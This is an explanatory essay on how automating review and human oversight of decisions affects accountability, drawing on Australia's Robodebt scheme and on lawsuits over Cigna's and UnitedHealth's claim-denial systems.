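# How Automating Review and Oversight Affects Accountability When Organisations Use AI

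## What a review step does for accountability

Many organisations do not let one person make an important decision alone. A manager countersigns a large payment, and a second engineer reads a change to a program before it goes live. Each is a review step, where someone must check a decision or action before it takes effect. Software now performs many such checks, and some organisations use AI both to make a decision and to check it. This affects speed, cost and error rates, but also accountability, which is the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

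Suppose a benefits agency pays a woman a supplement for single parents, which ends under the rules if a partner moves in. A comparison of address records shows a second adult at her flat. A caseworker phones her, learns that the man is her brother, staying for six weeks after an operation, and records this in the file. A team leader with a savings target reads the note and recommends stopping the payment anyway, but the authorising officer declines to sign. A year later the agency connects the address comparison directly to the payment system. A match now stops the supplement overnight and triggers a letter, and no official sees the file.

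Having three officials involved had four effects. They caught an error, because the phone call turned up a fact that was in no database. They left a written reason that the woman or a tribunal could read later. The authorising officer became a witness who knew what the team leader had wanted and could have told someone. One of the officials also had the chance to refuse.

These functions place different requirements on a reviewer. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine reasons why a regulator might want a person involved in an automated decision, including correcting errors, justifying the outcome, slowing the machine down and taking the blame. They point out that a person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while a person who justifies a decision needs insight into how the machine reached it but no power over it. A witness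 needs only to see what happened. A reviewer who is expected to refuse needs the most, namely authority and some protection from their boss afterwards. The scholars' list, which they call illustrative, does not include witnessing. A forum post, *Keep humans in the loop*, comes closer to the refusal function, describing workers who object when something is likely to cause harm and managers who respond to the objection. Objection, refusal and disclosure by insiders together make up internal dissent.

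A case from Michigan gives a rough measure of how much human review reduces errors. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, and began taking money from wages and tax refunds when people didn't answer. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of the system's fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer took part. The error rate was roughly half as high with a reviewer, but almost half of those findings were still wrong. Because this was not an experiment, the cases that reached a person may have differed from the rest.

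### Testing the example against Bovens's definition

The definition of accountability above follows Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes a relationship between an actor, which may be one official or a whole organisation, and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or professional tribunal. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because, without it, an organisation is only supplying information. Publishing data is not accountability either, since no particular forum has to examine it.

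Much of this remains in the automated agency, at least formally. The agency is a legal body, so there is still an actor, and the woman can appeal to a tribunal, so there is still a forum. The tribunal can still judge the decision wrong. If the same faulty match affected ten thousand households, judgement may even be easier, because one flaw explains every case.

Explanation and questioning are weakened more. The letter can state which rule applied, but nobody can justify stopping this woman's payment, because nobody considered her case. The tribunal could once have asked the caseworker what the woman said on the phone. Now it can summon an engineer who understands the matching rule but knows nothing about her. Consequences can still fall on the agency's budget, but whether they reach any person depends on the visibility of control, meaning how easily an outsider can find out who set the system's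 rules, who approved them and who could have stopped them.

Bovens uses "accountability" only for what happens after the fact. A reviewer's refusal to sign an order steers conduct beforehand, so it falls under the wider category of control. But the refusal can matter a great deal later, because the unsigned order in the file shows that someone inside the agency saw the problem in time.

### Five ways a review step can change

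The agency in the example removed its review step. It had other options, and each would have left a tribunal with something different.

| Change | In the benefits agency | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | A match stops the payment and nothing checks it | The woman's right to appeal |
| Automated | A second program compares the match with tenancy and hospital records first | Error-catching, perhaps better than before, and a log; no witness |
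| Kept in name only | An officer approves 400 stop orders a day from a screen that shows a name and a button | A signature, and someone to blame |
| Bypassed | The rules still require approval, but a manager stops payments directly | A broken rule, which is evidence |
| Silenced | The officer refuses to sign and the agency moves her to another post | One refusal on file, and a warning to her colleagues |

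Removing the review step and bypassing it feel the same to the woman, but they differ for anyone investigating. Bypassing the step is a breach, while lawfully abolishing it is not. Abolishing it also spares the agency oversight friction, the delay and effort that the step added. Some of that friction is useful, because some harms come from the sheer speed of automated decisions.

In nominal review, a person formally checks a result without the time, information or authority to change it. This is the hardest change to spot from outside because the paperwork looks identical to that of a real review. The psychologist Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes how time pressure and productivity targets push officials from scrutiny towards routine acceptance, until review becomes "procedural theater". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026),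 in *Humanwashing*, use the title word, by analogy with greenwashing, to mean advertising a "human in the loop" who has no evident effect on the decisions.

An experiment suggests that people who oversee an AI without a real choice of action feel less responsible for the outcome. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, but a simulated AI greyed out unsafe ones, leaving participants with six, four, two or one, depending on their group. The researchers rigged the final flight to crash whatever participants chose. Accuracy in the earlier flights improved only when a single action was left, and participants in that group also felt less morally responsible for the crash. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants who felt less responsible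 did not hold the developer significantly more responsible. The participants were novices with nothing real at stake, and the study measured feelings of responsibility, which would not settle who was legally responsible.

### Automation bias, crumple zones and many hands

Reviewers with real authority may still fail to use it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether the user is accountable. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people ignore evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they see the evidence but still defer to the machine. An authorising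 officer who signs without opening the caseworker's note shows the weak form. An officer who reads about the brother in the note but signs anyway, because the screen lists a partner, shows the strong form.

The job itself is part of the cause. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) traces this to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people with monitoring, the role they perform worst. People have this kind of job when they must approve each action of a coding agent, an AI system that carries out many-step programming tasks with little human direction.

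Explaining the machine's output is a popular remedy for overreliance, but it often fails to make decisions more accurate, according to Conti's (2026) research review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. The review also found that putting more effort into verification reduces complacency. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* notes that making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's recommendation reduces overreliance too, though people prefer designs that do not require this.

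When a reviewer fails in this way and harm follows, the blame tends to fall on the people closest to the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that buckles in a crash, except that the operator absorbs the blame and the technological system is protected. Her main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and the operators, who had no direct reading of the cooling water level, thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored trouble with the plant's filters, and designers had built a control room that hid the reactor's condition, but headlines and press coverage mainly blamed the operators. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that when AI systems with a human in the loop fail,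 the causes are often outside the human's control, and that the law should avoid scapegoating the human.

The crumple zone needs a human to take the blame, which gives an organisation a reason to keep a nominal reviewer. If the benefits officer signs 400 orders a day, her signature is on every wrongful one. If the agency removes her, the blame may fall on its leadership or on nobody.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it becomes hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He calls this "the problem of many hands". Review steps can make it worse, because when three officials handle a file, each can assume that another one checked it properly. But removing those officials still leaves many people contributing to the decision. Somebody drafted the matching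 rule, somebody else supplied the address data, a contractor wrote the software and a manager bought it, and none of them ever met a claimant.

People in such conditions often make the excuse that if they hadn't done it, someone else would have. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that if the excuse clears one person, it clears each of the others in turn, and then no one is responsible. Thompson proposes naming particular people in advance as responsible for an organisation's design. They would need enough independence and inside knowledge to monitor the design and to change it or recommend changes. If the structure later fails, a forum knows whom to ask. At the benefits agency, a named person would answer for the link between the address records and the payment system. Thompson admits that this adds to the number of people involved, though with clearer duties, and that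 independence and inside knowledge are hard to combine, because the people who know an organisation best usually depend on it.

### The dispute over automated review

Defenders of automation such as Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai, in The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), argue that human judgement is itself inscrutable, biased and often unaccountable. Officials get tired, forget things and can hold only a few variables in working memory. Delays also do harm. The US tax authority estimated in early 2022 that it still had as many as 35 million returns from the previous year to process. On this view, the fair test is whether the software does better than the existing human process, with proper validation and planning for accountability.

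Evidence about errors supports those who favour automating review. Wilson and colleagues, who are sceptical of automation, cite a review of over a hundred studies in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Where the AI performed better than the person, adding the person made the result worse. Better models would make that problem more common.

The defenders also argue that automated decisions are easier to inspect. When an algorithm makes the decision, plaintiffs can examine the code, as *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) observes. A committee's real reasons may exist only in its members' minds, and questioning those members through testimony almost certainly costs more than examining code. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) goes further and claims that algorithms should make discrimination easier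 to prove. When people and software share a decision, good records would also show each time a person overrode the software.

Critics respond that a record of a decision is no substitute for someone who can answer questions about it. Even the designers of some systems cannot explain how those systems reach a conclusion, and a claimant cannot ask a program how it took her brother's operation into account. Software also cannot object on grounds that nobody wrote into it. It can block a payment stop that fails a test, but it will not recognise that the test is unjust and tell a journalist.

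They also say that automation moves decisions to people nobody sees. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described large public agencies in which front-line officials had disappeared and system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. In the benefits agency, an engineer who decides how closely two addresses must match also decides how many families lose money, probably without thinking of it as a benefits decision. Managers may lose sight of such choices as well. Logothetis, in *AI risks turning organizations into self-serving organisms if humans removed*, describes a study which argues that replacing human interpretation can make it hard for senior managers to engage with the process. The study is theoretical and includes no measurements.

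Each side relies on an assumption that often fails. The case for inspection holds only if somebody keeps the records and a forum can obtain them, and *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* concedes that without such safeguards detection could become harder than it is now. A log of individual cases also omits the decisions behind the system. It would show that a match stopped the woman's payment at two in the morning, but not the meeting at which a manager chose to connect the two systems. The critics tend to assume that an official has time to read the file and enough job security to refuse. Where officers sign 400 orders a day, automating the check removes very little scrutiny.

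The two sides also mostly consider different things. The defenders' best evidence concerns errors and written reasons, which an agency can measure or store. Witnesses and refusals produce few numbers, so an agency could lose both while its error rate improved.

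## Robodebt: an Australian welfare agency removes human checks

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a debt-recovery scheme, known as Robodebt, against people it suspected of under-reporting their wages while on welfare benefits. The scheme resembled the invented example of a benefits agency whose data match stops a woman's supplement overnight, but it went back over past years and demanded money people had already spent. The software used fixed rules rather than machine learning. It compared two income figures, spread one evenly over a period and applied the rules to the result.

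Outsiders know far more about Robodebt than about most newer systems because a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, documented it. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses testified. The findings draw on Cabinet papers and legal advice that a government would normally keep confidential (overview reprinted by the Tasmanian Times in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, 2023).

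### From an officer's check to an automatic debt

Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. The Department of Human Services paid benefits and recovered overpayments, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy and law. Long before Robodebt, Human Services compared the pay employers had reported to the tax office with the pay recipients had declared while on benefits. Each year it selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment for compliance officers to review. An officer read each file and asked the recipient whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The department decided whether to raise a debt only after these checks.

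Under Robodebt the department treated the tax figure as enough to raise a debt, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. It sent recipients a letter telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, couldn't document another figure, or agreed that the tax figure was right, the system averaged that figure over the period and calculated a debt. The department could add a 10% penalty, and it then took the money out of current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

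Recipients now had to do the checking themselves, by proving what they had earned up to five years earlier. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some letters went to addresses that people had left years before. The staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number to force people to respond online.

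The department had reason to expect that many people would never respond, because only about 40% of recipients made contact in its 2015 pilots. By late January 2017, according to the department's own figures, 76% of the people subject to the online system had debts based on averaging, a total of 99,404. In September 2016 the department had gone from a trial with around 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

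### How averaging created false debts

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the financial year, then loses her job and lives on benefits alone for the second half. She reports this correctly. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$13,000 during the year, and the system divides that by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.

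| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes | A$500 | A$500 |

The system now has her earning A$500 in every fortnight in which she declared nothing. The debt it claims from her is:

claimed debt = the sum, over all fortnights on benefits, of (benefit paid − benefit due on the averaged income)

For example, under an invented rule simpler than the real one, a person may earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. Averaged earnings of A$500 a fortnight would cut her benefit by A$200 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that would make a debt of A$2,600, or A$2,860 with the penalty, even though she owes nothing.

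The error would not have occurred in her case if her employer had given exact dates. The system usually averaged income over the period the employer declared, so declaring July to December would have put A$1,000 in each fortnight she worked and nothing in the rest. But employers did not have to specify a period shorter than the financial year. Even exact dates would not have been enough for casual workers, because their hours change from one fortnight to the next.

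Logging in could make things worse. If the woman correctly confirmed that she had earned A$13,000, the system used her answer to raise the debt, and nobody had warned her that it would. The notice that followed did not explain the calculation. Under the old process, an officer who phoned her would have learned within a minute that she had stopped work in December.

### Debts, refunds and settlements

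Counts of the people affected differ. The government refunded about 381,000 people. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) gives an estimate of about 450,000, and the Prime Minister of Australia, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, spoke of more than 500,000 victims. Two men, Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, took their own lives after receiving Robodebt notices.

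In 2020 the government announced that it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million and wrote off A$1.751 billion. The false debts came to somewhat less than those sums, since some recipients did owe some money.

The recipients had also brought a class action, which the government settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, says in *New robodebt class action settlement* that claimants received about A$112 million in 2022. Their lawyers appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people had registered. The lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028,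 more than eight years after the scheme ended.

The budget package that contained Robodebt was meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) puts the cost to the government at about A$565 million, a figure that predates the second settlement.

### Where the objections stopped

People objected to averaging before the scheme existed and at every stage afterwards. In late 2014, Social Services' own lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, officials told the responsible ministers in a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. The Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

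By 3 March officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that omitted the warning, did not mention averaging and said no legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a later investigation of six people involved, partly explains the change. On 27 February Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the revised plan would not involve averaging. He also deleted the reference to averaging from the draft.

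A committee of Cabinet ministers approved the proposal on 25 March. It was one of 51 from the social services portfolio alone. The committee met almost constantly for six to eight weeks before the budget, for four to six hours at a time. Its members worked mainly from the finance department's summaries and usually paid little attention to the attached proposals. On this account, the committee's approval came close to nominal review. The ministers had the authority to stop the scheme, but they had little time and a misleading document.

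Some Human Services staff who had done the old checks could see what had changed. In February 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, directly because she was concerned that Campbell was being misled. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes Taylor describing "a very dramatic change" in how staff assessed income and calculated debts. At the time, ministers were telling the public that nothing had changed. Taylor's message, like the lawyers' warning two years earlier, went to someone with the power to act, but the scheme continued. Legal protection for public employees who object would not by itself have made anyone act on Taylor's email.

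The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017 after newspapers reported many wrong debts. Human Services paused the online system to make repairs. Social Services obtained a new opinion from an in-house lawyer, who supported averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. The department gave the Ombudsman this opinion and withheld the one from 2014. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but said Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct the tax data. But the plan had always let them do this. The anti-corruption investigators later found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

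In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported many technical faults but concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Human Services staff had contributed a good deal to the report. Ministers and officials then cited it as proof that the scheme was legal when responding to journalists, academics and a critical Senate committee. The inquiry therefore made the scheme easier to defend, an example of how an oversight body that accepts a false account can do more damage than one that never asks for an account.

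Recipients could also go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. Tribunal members set aside individual debts because an average alone could not prove what someone had earned. Human Services complied with each ruling but kept averaging other recipients' incomes. Under the departments' own arrangements, it should have referred such rulings to Social Services so that the two could consider an appeal, which would have taken the question to a higher level of the tribunal. It generally neither referred the rulings nor appealed. The tribunal did not publish first-level rulings, so a person with an identical debt could not find out that someone else had already won.

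Automated decisions can be easier to judge because the same flaw affects every case. A tribunal member who overturned one Robodebt had, in effect, found the flaw in all of them. But the finding could help other people only if somebody applied it to their cases, and the department did not want to do that.

In mid-2018 Human Services did refer one tribunal decision to Social Services. The tribunal member had relied on an article by a former member, Professor Carney. Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice and in August received a draft, which concluded that the law did not permit using averaged tax data to determine entitlement. Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it. The government had already hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to fix problems with the scheme and had similarly never taken delivery of its critical report.

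In 2019 two recipients, Masterton and Amato, took the government to the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt. Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who advised in September that averaged data could not prove a debt without other evidence that the person's income was steady. The government settled Amato's case, and the court declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, about five years after the first legal warning, the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone.

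### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis. It also found very little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and public servants who went to great lengths to please ministers who wanted savings. The Commission thought the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were clear enough by early 2017 that the government should have abandoned it or changed it drastically. Ministers instead attacked the people who complained. The Commission also criticised the bodies that should have acted as a check, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal.

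In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission made harsher findings about six people and referred them for investigation. It found that Morrison knew averaging needed new legislation, did nothing to ensure that the departments prepared it, and gave untrue evidence about an established practice of averaging. It found that Campbell was knowingly involved in misleading the Cabinet committee.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission reached different conclusions about most of these people. In March 2026 it found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Several witnesses told it that officers really had averaged income as a last resort for years. It also accepted that Morrison had relied, as ministers normally do, on the departments' assurance that no legislation was needed. Morrison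 (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the outcome as a rejection of the earlier findings. The investigators still agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of serious maladministration, which they distinguished from corruption.

Two official inquiries, working from many of the same documents, disagreed about what a minister knew and should have asked. Few outsiders will ever have as much material on an automated system as these investigators had, yet it was still not fully clear who had been in control eleven years after the decision.

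The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. The first was that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Under this framework, departments would tell people in plain language when they use automated decisions and how these work, people would have a clear path to review, and independent experts would be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. The second was that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit such systems, including for fairness and bias. Neither would require an official to examine each case, but a separate recommendation on debt recovery would have staff consider each person's circumstances before collecting.

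Other recommendations closely match the points where objections had stalled. Departments should consult front-line staff when designing a programme, and should review the staff's feedback. Departments should also finalise draft legal advice within three months or write down why they have not. The tribunal's successor should publish first-level social security rulings that reach significant legal conclusions.

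### Sanctions and reforms by 2026

The inquiry into individual public servants ended in September 2024. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024), reviewers examined 16 people and found that 12 had breached the public service's code of conduct, 97 times in all. The four who still worked in the public service received sanctions ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions. The others had resigned or retired and received no sanctions.

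Former heads of departments had argued that the law gave the Commission no clear power to investigate them, and parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 before the reviewers could finish. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* attributes 12 breaches to Campbell, including failing to ensure that the department sought legal advice and creating a culture that prevented staff from raising problems properly. According to a statement on the inquiry by ACOSS, the national welfare council, Campbell and a later head, Renée Leon, had 25 breaches between them. Their only formal penalty was that they must disclose the findings when seeking public service work.

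The anti-corruption body at first decided, in April 2024, to take no action on the six referrals. After complaints, its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and the body appointed an outsider to reconsider the decision. The investigators who then took over could compel people to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use the key admissions obtained this way as evidence in a criminal trial. Without those admissions there was too little evidence to prove an offence by Withnell or Wilson, both of whom had already retired, so the investigators referred nobody for prosecution. In Bovens's terms, a forum had finally obtained an explanation, but the method it used prevented the most serious consequences.

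The government, and therefore taxpayers, bore most of the financial cost. When Justice Jonathan Beach approved the 2026 settlement, he criticised officials who had been "insulated and detached" from the effects of what they did.

Ministers Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek said in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* that the government had accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. The Commission numbered 56 recommendations but also listed a 57th without a number, which would make it harder for governments to keep papers secret merely by calling them Cabinet documents. By February 2026 the government had implemented the recommendations that require budget proposals to disclose legal advice and departments to assist the Ombudsman. In 2023, iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government had committed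 to considering a legal framework and an audit body for automation.

### Did the policy or the automation cause the harm?

Some observers think automation gets too much of the blame, because the policy was unlawful and the software merely carried it out. Nataliya Ilyushina, an economist quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, said that "it is not the machine that failed" but people's judgement about what the machine could do. The Allens Hub (2023), a technology law centre, argued in a submission to the Royal Commission that automated decisions can be faster, cheaper and more transparent while respecting administrative law.

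The chronology supports this view. In 2015, before the online platform existed, Human Services staff ran a version of Robodebt by hand, using the same tax figures to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond. The unlawful rule could therefore be applied without a computer. The anti-corruption investigators also concluded that competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the scheme in its original form.

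The Royal Commission wrote that automation in Robodebt, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). The obvious reason is volume, since officers who could review 20,000 files a year could not have raised false debts at anything like the online system's rate. The expected savings depended on that volume and on processing most cases without staff. Economic Justice Australia told a Senate committee that a data match should only trigger an investigation by an officer (committee report reproduced on the blog barnoldlaw, 2022). That would have dealt with the legal problem, but it would also have removed most of the savings that made the scheme attractive to the budget committee. The unlawful policy and the automation were therefore hard to separate in practice.

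They were also connected in how officials understood the law. Two of the scheme's developers at Human Services, Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, honestly believed that it did not change how the department assessed income. They reasoned that officers had always averaged when they could find nothing better, and that the new system did the same when a recipient supplied nothing better. But the new system removed the officer's search for payslips and employer records. The developers seem to have seen that search as work needed to reach the answer, when it usually gave the department its evidence of a debt. Some of the older debts, where an officer searched, found nothing and averaged anyway, were probably unsound for the same reason, but there were far fewer of them.

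Automation is harder to blame for the failure of accountability than for the debts themselves. Officials kept the legal problem out of sight by leaving a word out of a Cabinet paper, misleading an ombudsman and not acting on a draft legal opinion, all of which they could have done in a department full of caseworkers. Automation had a narrower effect. It produced notices that nobody could follow, so recipients struggled to work out what to appeal against, and it left fewer officials who had looked at a case and could explain it. It may also make warnings like Taylor's less likely in future. Taylor could describe a dramatic change because she knew how the department had assessed income before, and an agency that had automated the work from the start would have no employee with that knowledge.

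## Health insurers: human sign-off on computer-generated claim denials

Robodebt took officers out of individual cases. American health insurers have less freedom to do this, because many state laws, and often the insurers' own contracts, require a doctor's involvement before the company refuses to pay on medical grounds. Lawsuits allege that Cigna used its doctors only to sign denials and that UnitedHealth replaced doctors with software. Both companies deny the allegations, and by autumn 2026 no court had decided who was right.

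### Why a doctor makes the denial

Health insurers generally pay only for medically necessary care, meaning roughly care that the patient's condition calls for by accepted medical standards. An insurer can check this before treatment (prior authorisation), during a stay in a facility, or afterwards, when the bill arrives. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described the usual process for a bill. Staff enter the claim, a nurse screens it, and a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, reviews it. Regulators told the reporters that they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records and use their own expertise.

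This review step applies mainly to refusals, because the patient bears the loss when a claim is wrongly refused. An insurer can approve a claim without a doctor, since a mistaken approval loses the insurer's own money. The doctor's time also makes refusing expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna saved money by paying for cheap tests. This expense was protecting patients with small claims, although probably nobody had designed it to.

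### How Cigna's PxDx works

In 2010 Cigna hired Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, to help find savings. His team drew up a list of tests and procedures and the illnesses for which Cigna would accept each one. The company called it PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". When a doctor bills Cigna for a listed procedure, software compares the procedure code with the diagnosis code on the bill. Cigna pays automatically if the two match. Otherwise, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director in a batch. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. According to former employees, the director signs the whole batch electronically without opening any patient's file.

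An internal presentation from 2014 shows why this was attractive. Cigna was then paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Its officials estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Even at $200 a claim, a conventional review would have cost more than it saved. Cigna added the test. In this case, PxDx removed the expense that had made it pointless to deny these claims, rather than replacing a careful doctor, since no doctor had been reviewing them.

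ProPublica's best-known figure is that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In a ProPublica follow-up that May, the reporters attributed the average to internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. An average of this kind is total time divided by number of claims:

300,000 claims × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

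The total review time is about two and a half working weeks for one person. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. At the average pace, that would take around 40 hours. Two others denied more than 80,000 and 63,000, so if these figures cover the same period, three people signed most of the denials.

Doctors may have examined a few claims properly, but an average of 1.2 seconds per claim is too short for them to have read the file in most cases. The former doctor who described clicking said that 50 claims took about ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. If doctors handled 99% of claims at that speed and spent 100 seconds on each of the rest, the average would be about 1.2 seconds.

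### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) answered that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and that the denials make up less than 1% of its claims. It said that the review denies nobody care because it happens after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra when Cigna denies a claim. In a longer undated reply, Cigna said that it automatically pays 94% of PxDx claims and that a doctor whose claim is denied can resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code. It also said that savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

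These numbers are consistent with ProPublica's. If 6% of PxDx claims fail, 300,000 denials in two months imply about five million claims, most of them paid at once. But the 94% is irrelevant to how the other 6% were handled, and accounts of that conflict. Cigna says its process ensures that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. Muney, who created the system, told ProPublica that PxDx claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse".

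Cigna also insists that PxDx is not artificial intelligence or an algorithm, and in its formal answer to the lawsuit it again denied that PxDx is an algorithm (Cigna, 2025). A lookup rule is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though a very simple one, and what it is called doesn't affect whether a doctor examined the claim.

There is a reasonable case for using software to check claims. Cigna lists more than 200 diagnoses that justify a vitamin D test, and a program can check a bill against 200 codes more consistently than a tired doctor can. Muney argued that manual review would require hiring many more doctors and make medicine more expensive. If that is right, the straightforward course would be to deny the claim by software and tell the patient so, but Cigna's letters carried a doctor's signature.

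One of those letters went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected that a vitamin D deficiency was causing his bone pain. A $350 test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. The error was corrected only when an outside reviewer found the test medically necessary, seven months after he had taken it. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

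### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Unlike PxDx, which applies a fixed list to bills for past treatment, nH Predict makes forecasts about patients who are still in care. UnitedHealth uses it in its Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that provide federal Medicare benefits to older and disabled people. The contractor naviHealth began reviewing care for these plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020.

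When a patient leaves hospital for a skilled nursing facility, nH Predict estimates how long the stay will last, how much therapy and improvement to expect, and where similar patients went afterwards. It draws on a database of about six million patients, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Wendell Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against insurers' practices.

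The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for almost a year of care, until he died. The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict, rather than doctors, decided when coverage ended for him and others.

Potter also reports that, according to internal documents, naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to averages over many patients. Even so, it would give staff a reason to prefer the estimate to their own judgement.

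UnitedHealth Group gives a different account in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve coverage but may not deny it. When a coordinator cannot establish that care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors. These doctors, according to the company, examine each patient's clinical information, apply Medicare's criteria and do not rely on nH Predict, which it describes as an aid to planning a patient's discharge.

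Both accounts could be partly true. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay, though it says their clinical judgement prevails. The forecast could therefore affect when coverage is questioned, even if the doctor who ends coverage never sees the forecast. If coordinators also had a target to meet, they would have had reason to refer patients around the predicted date. Nobody has proved that this happened, but software could influence denials in this way even though only doctors sign them.

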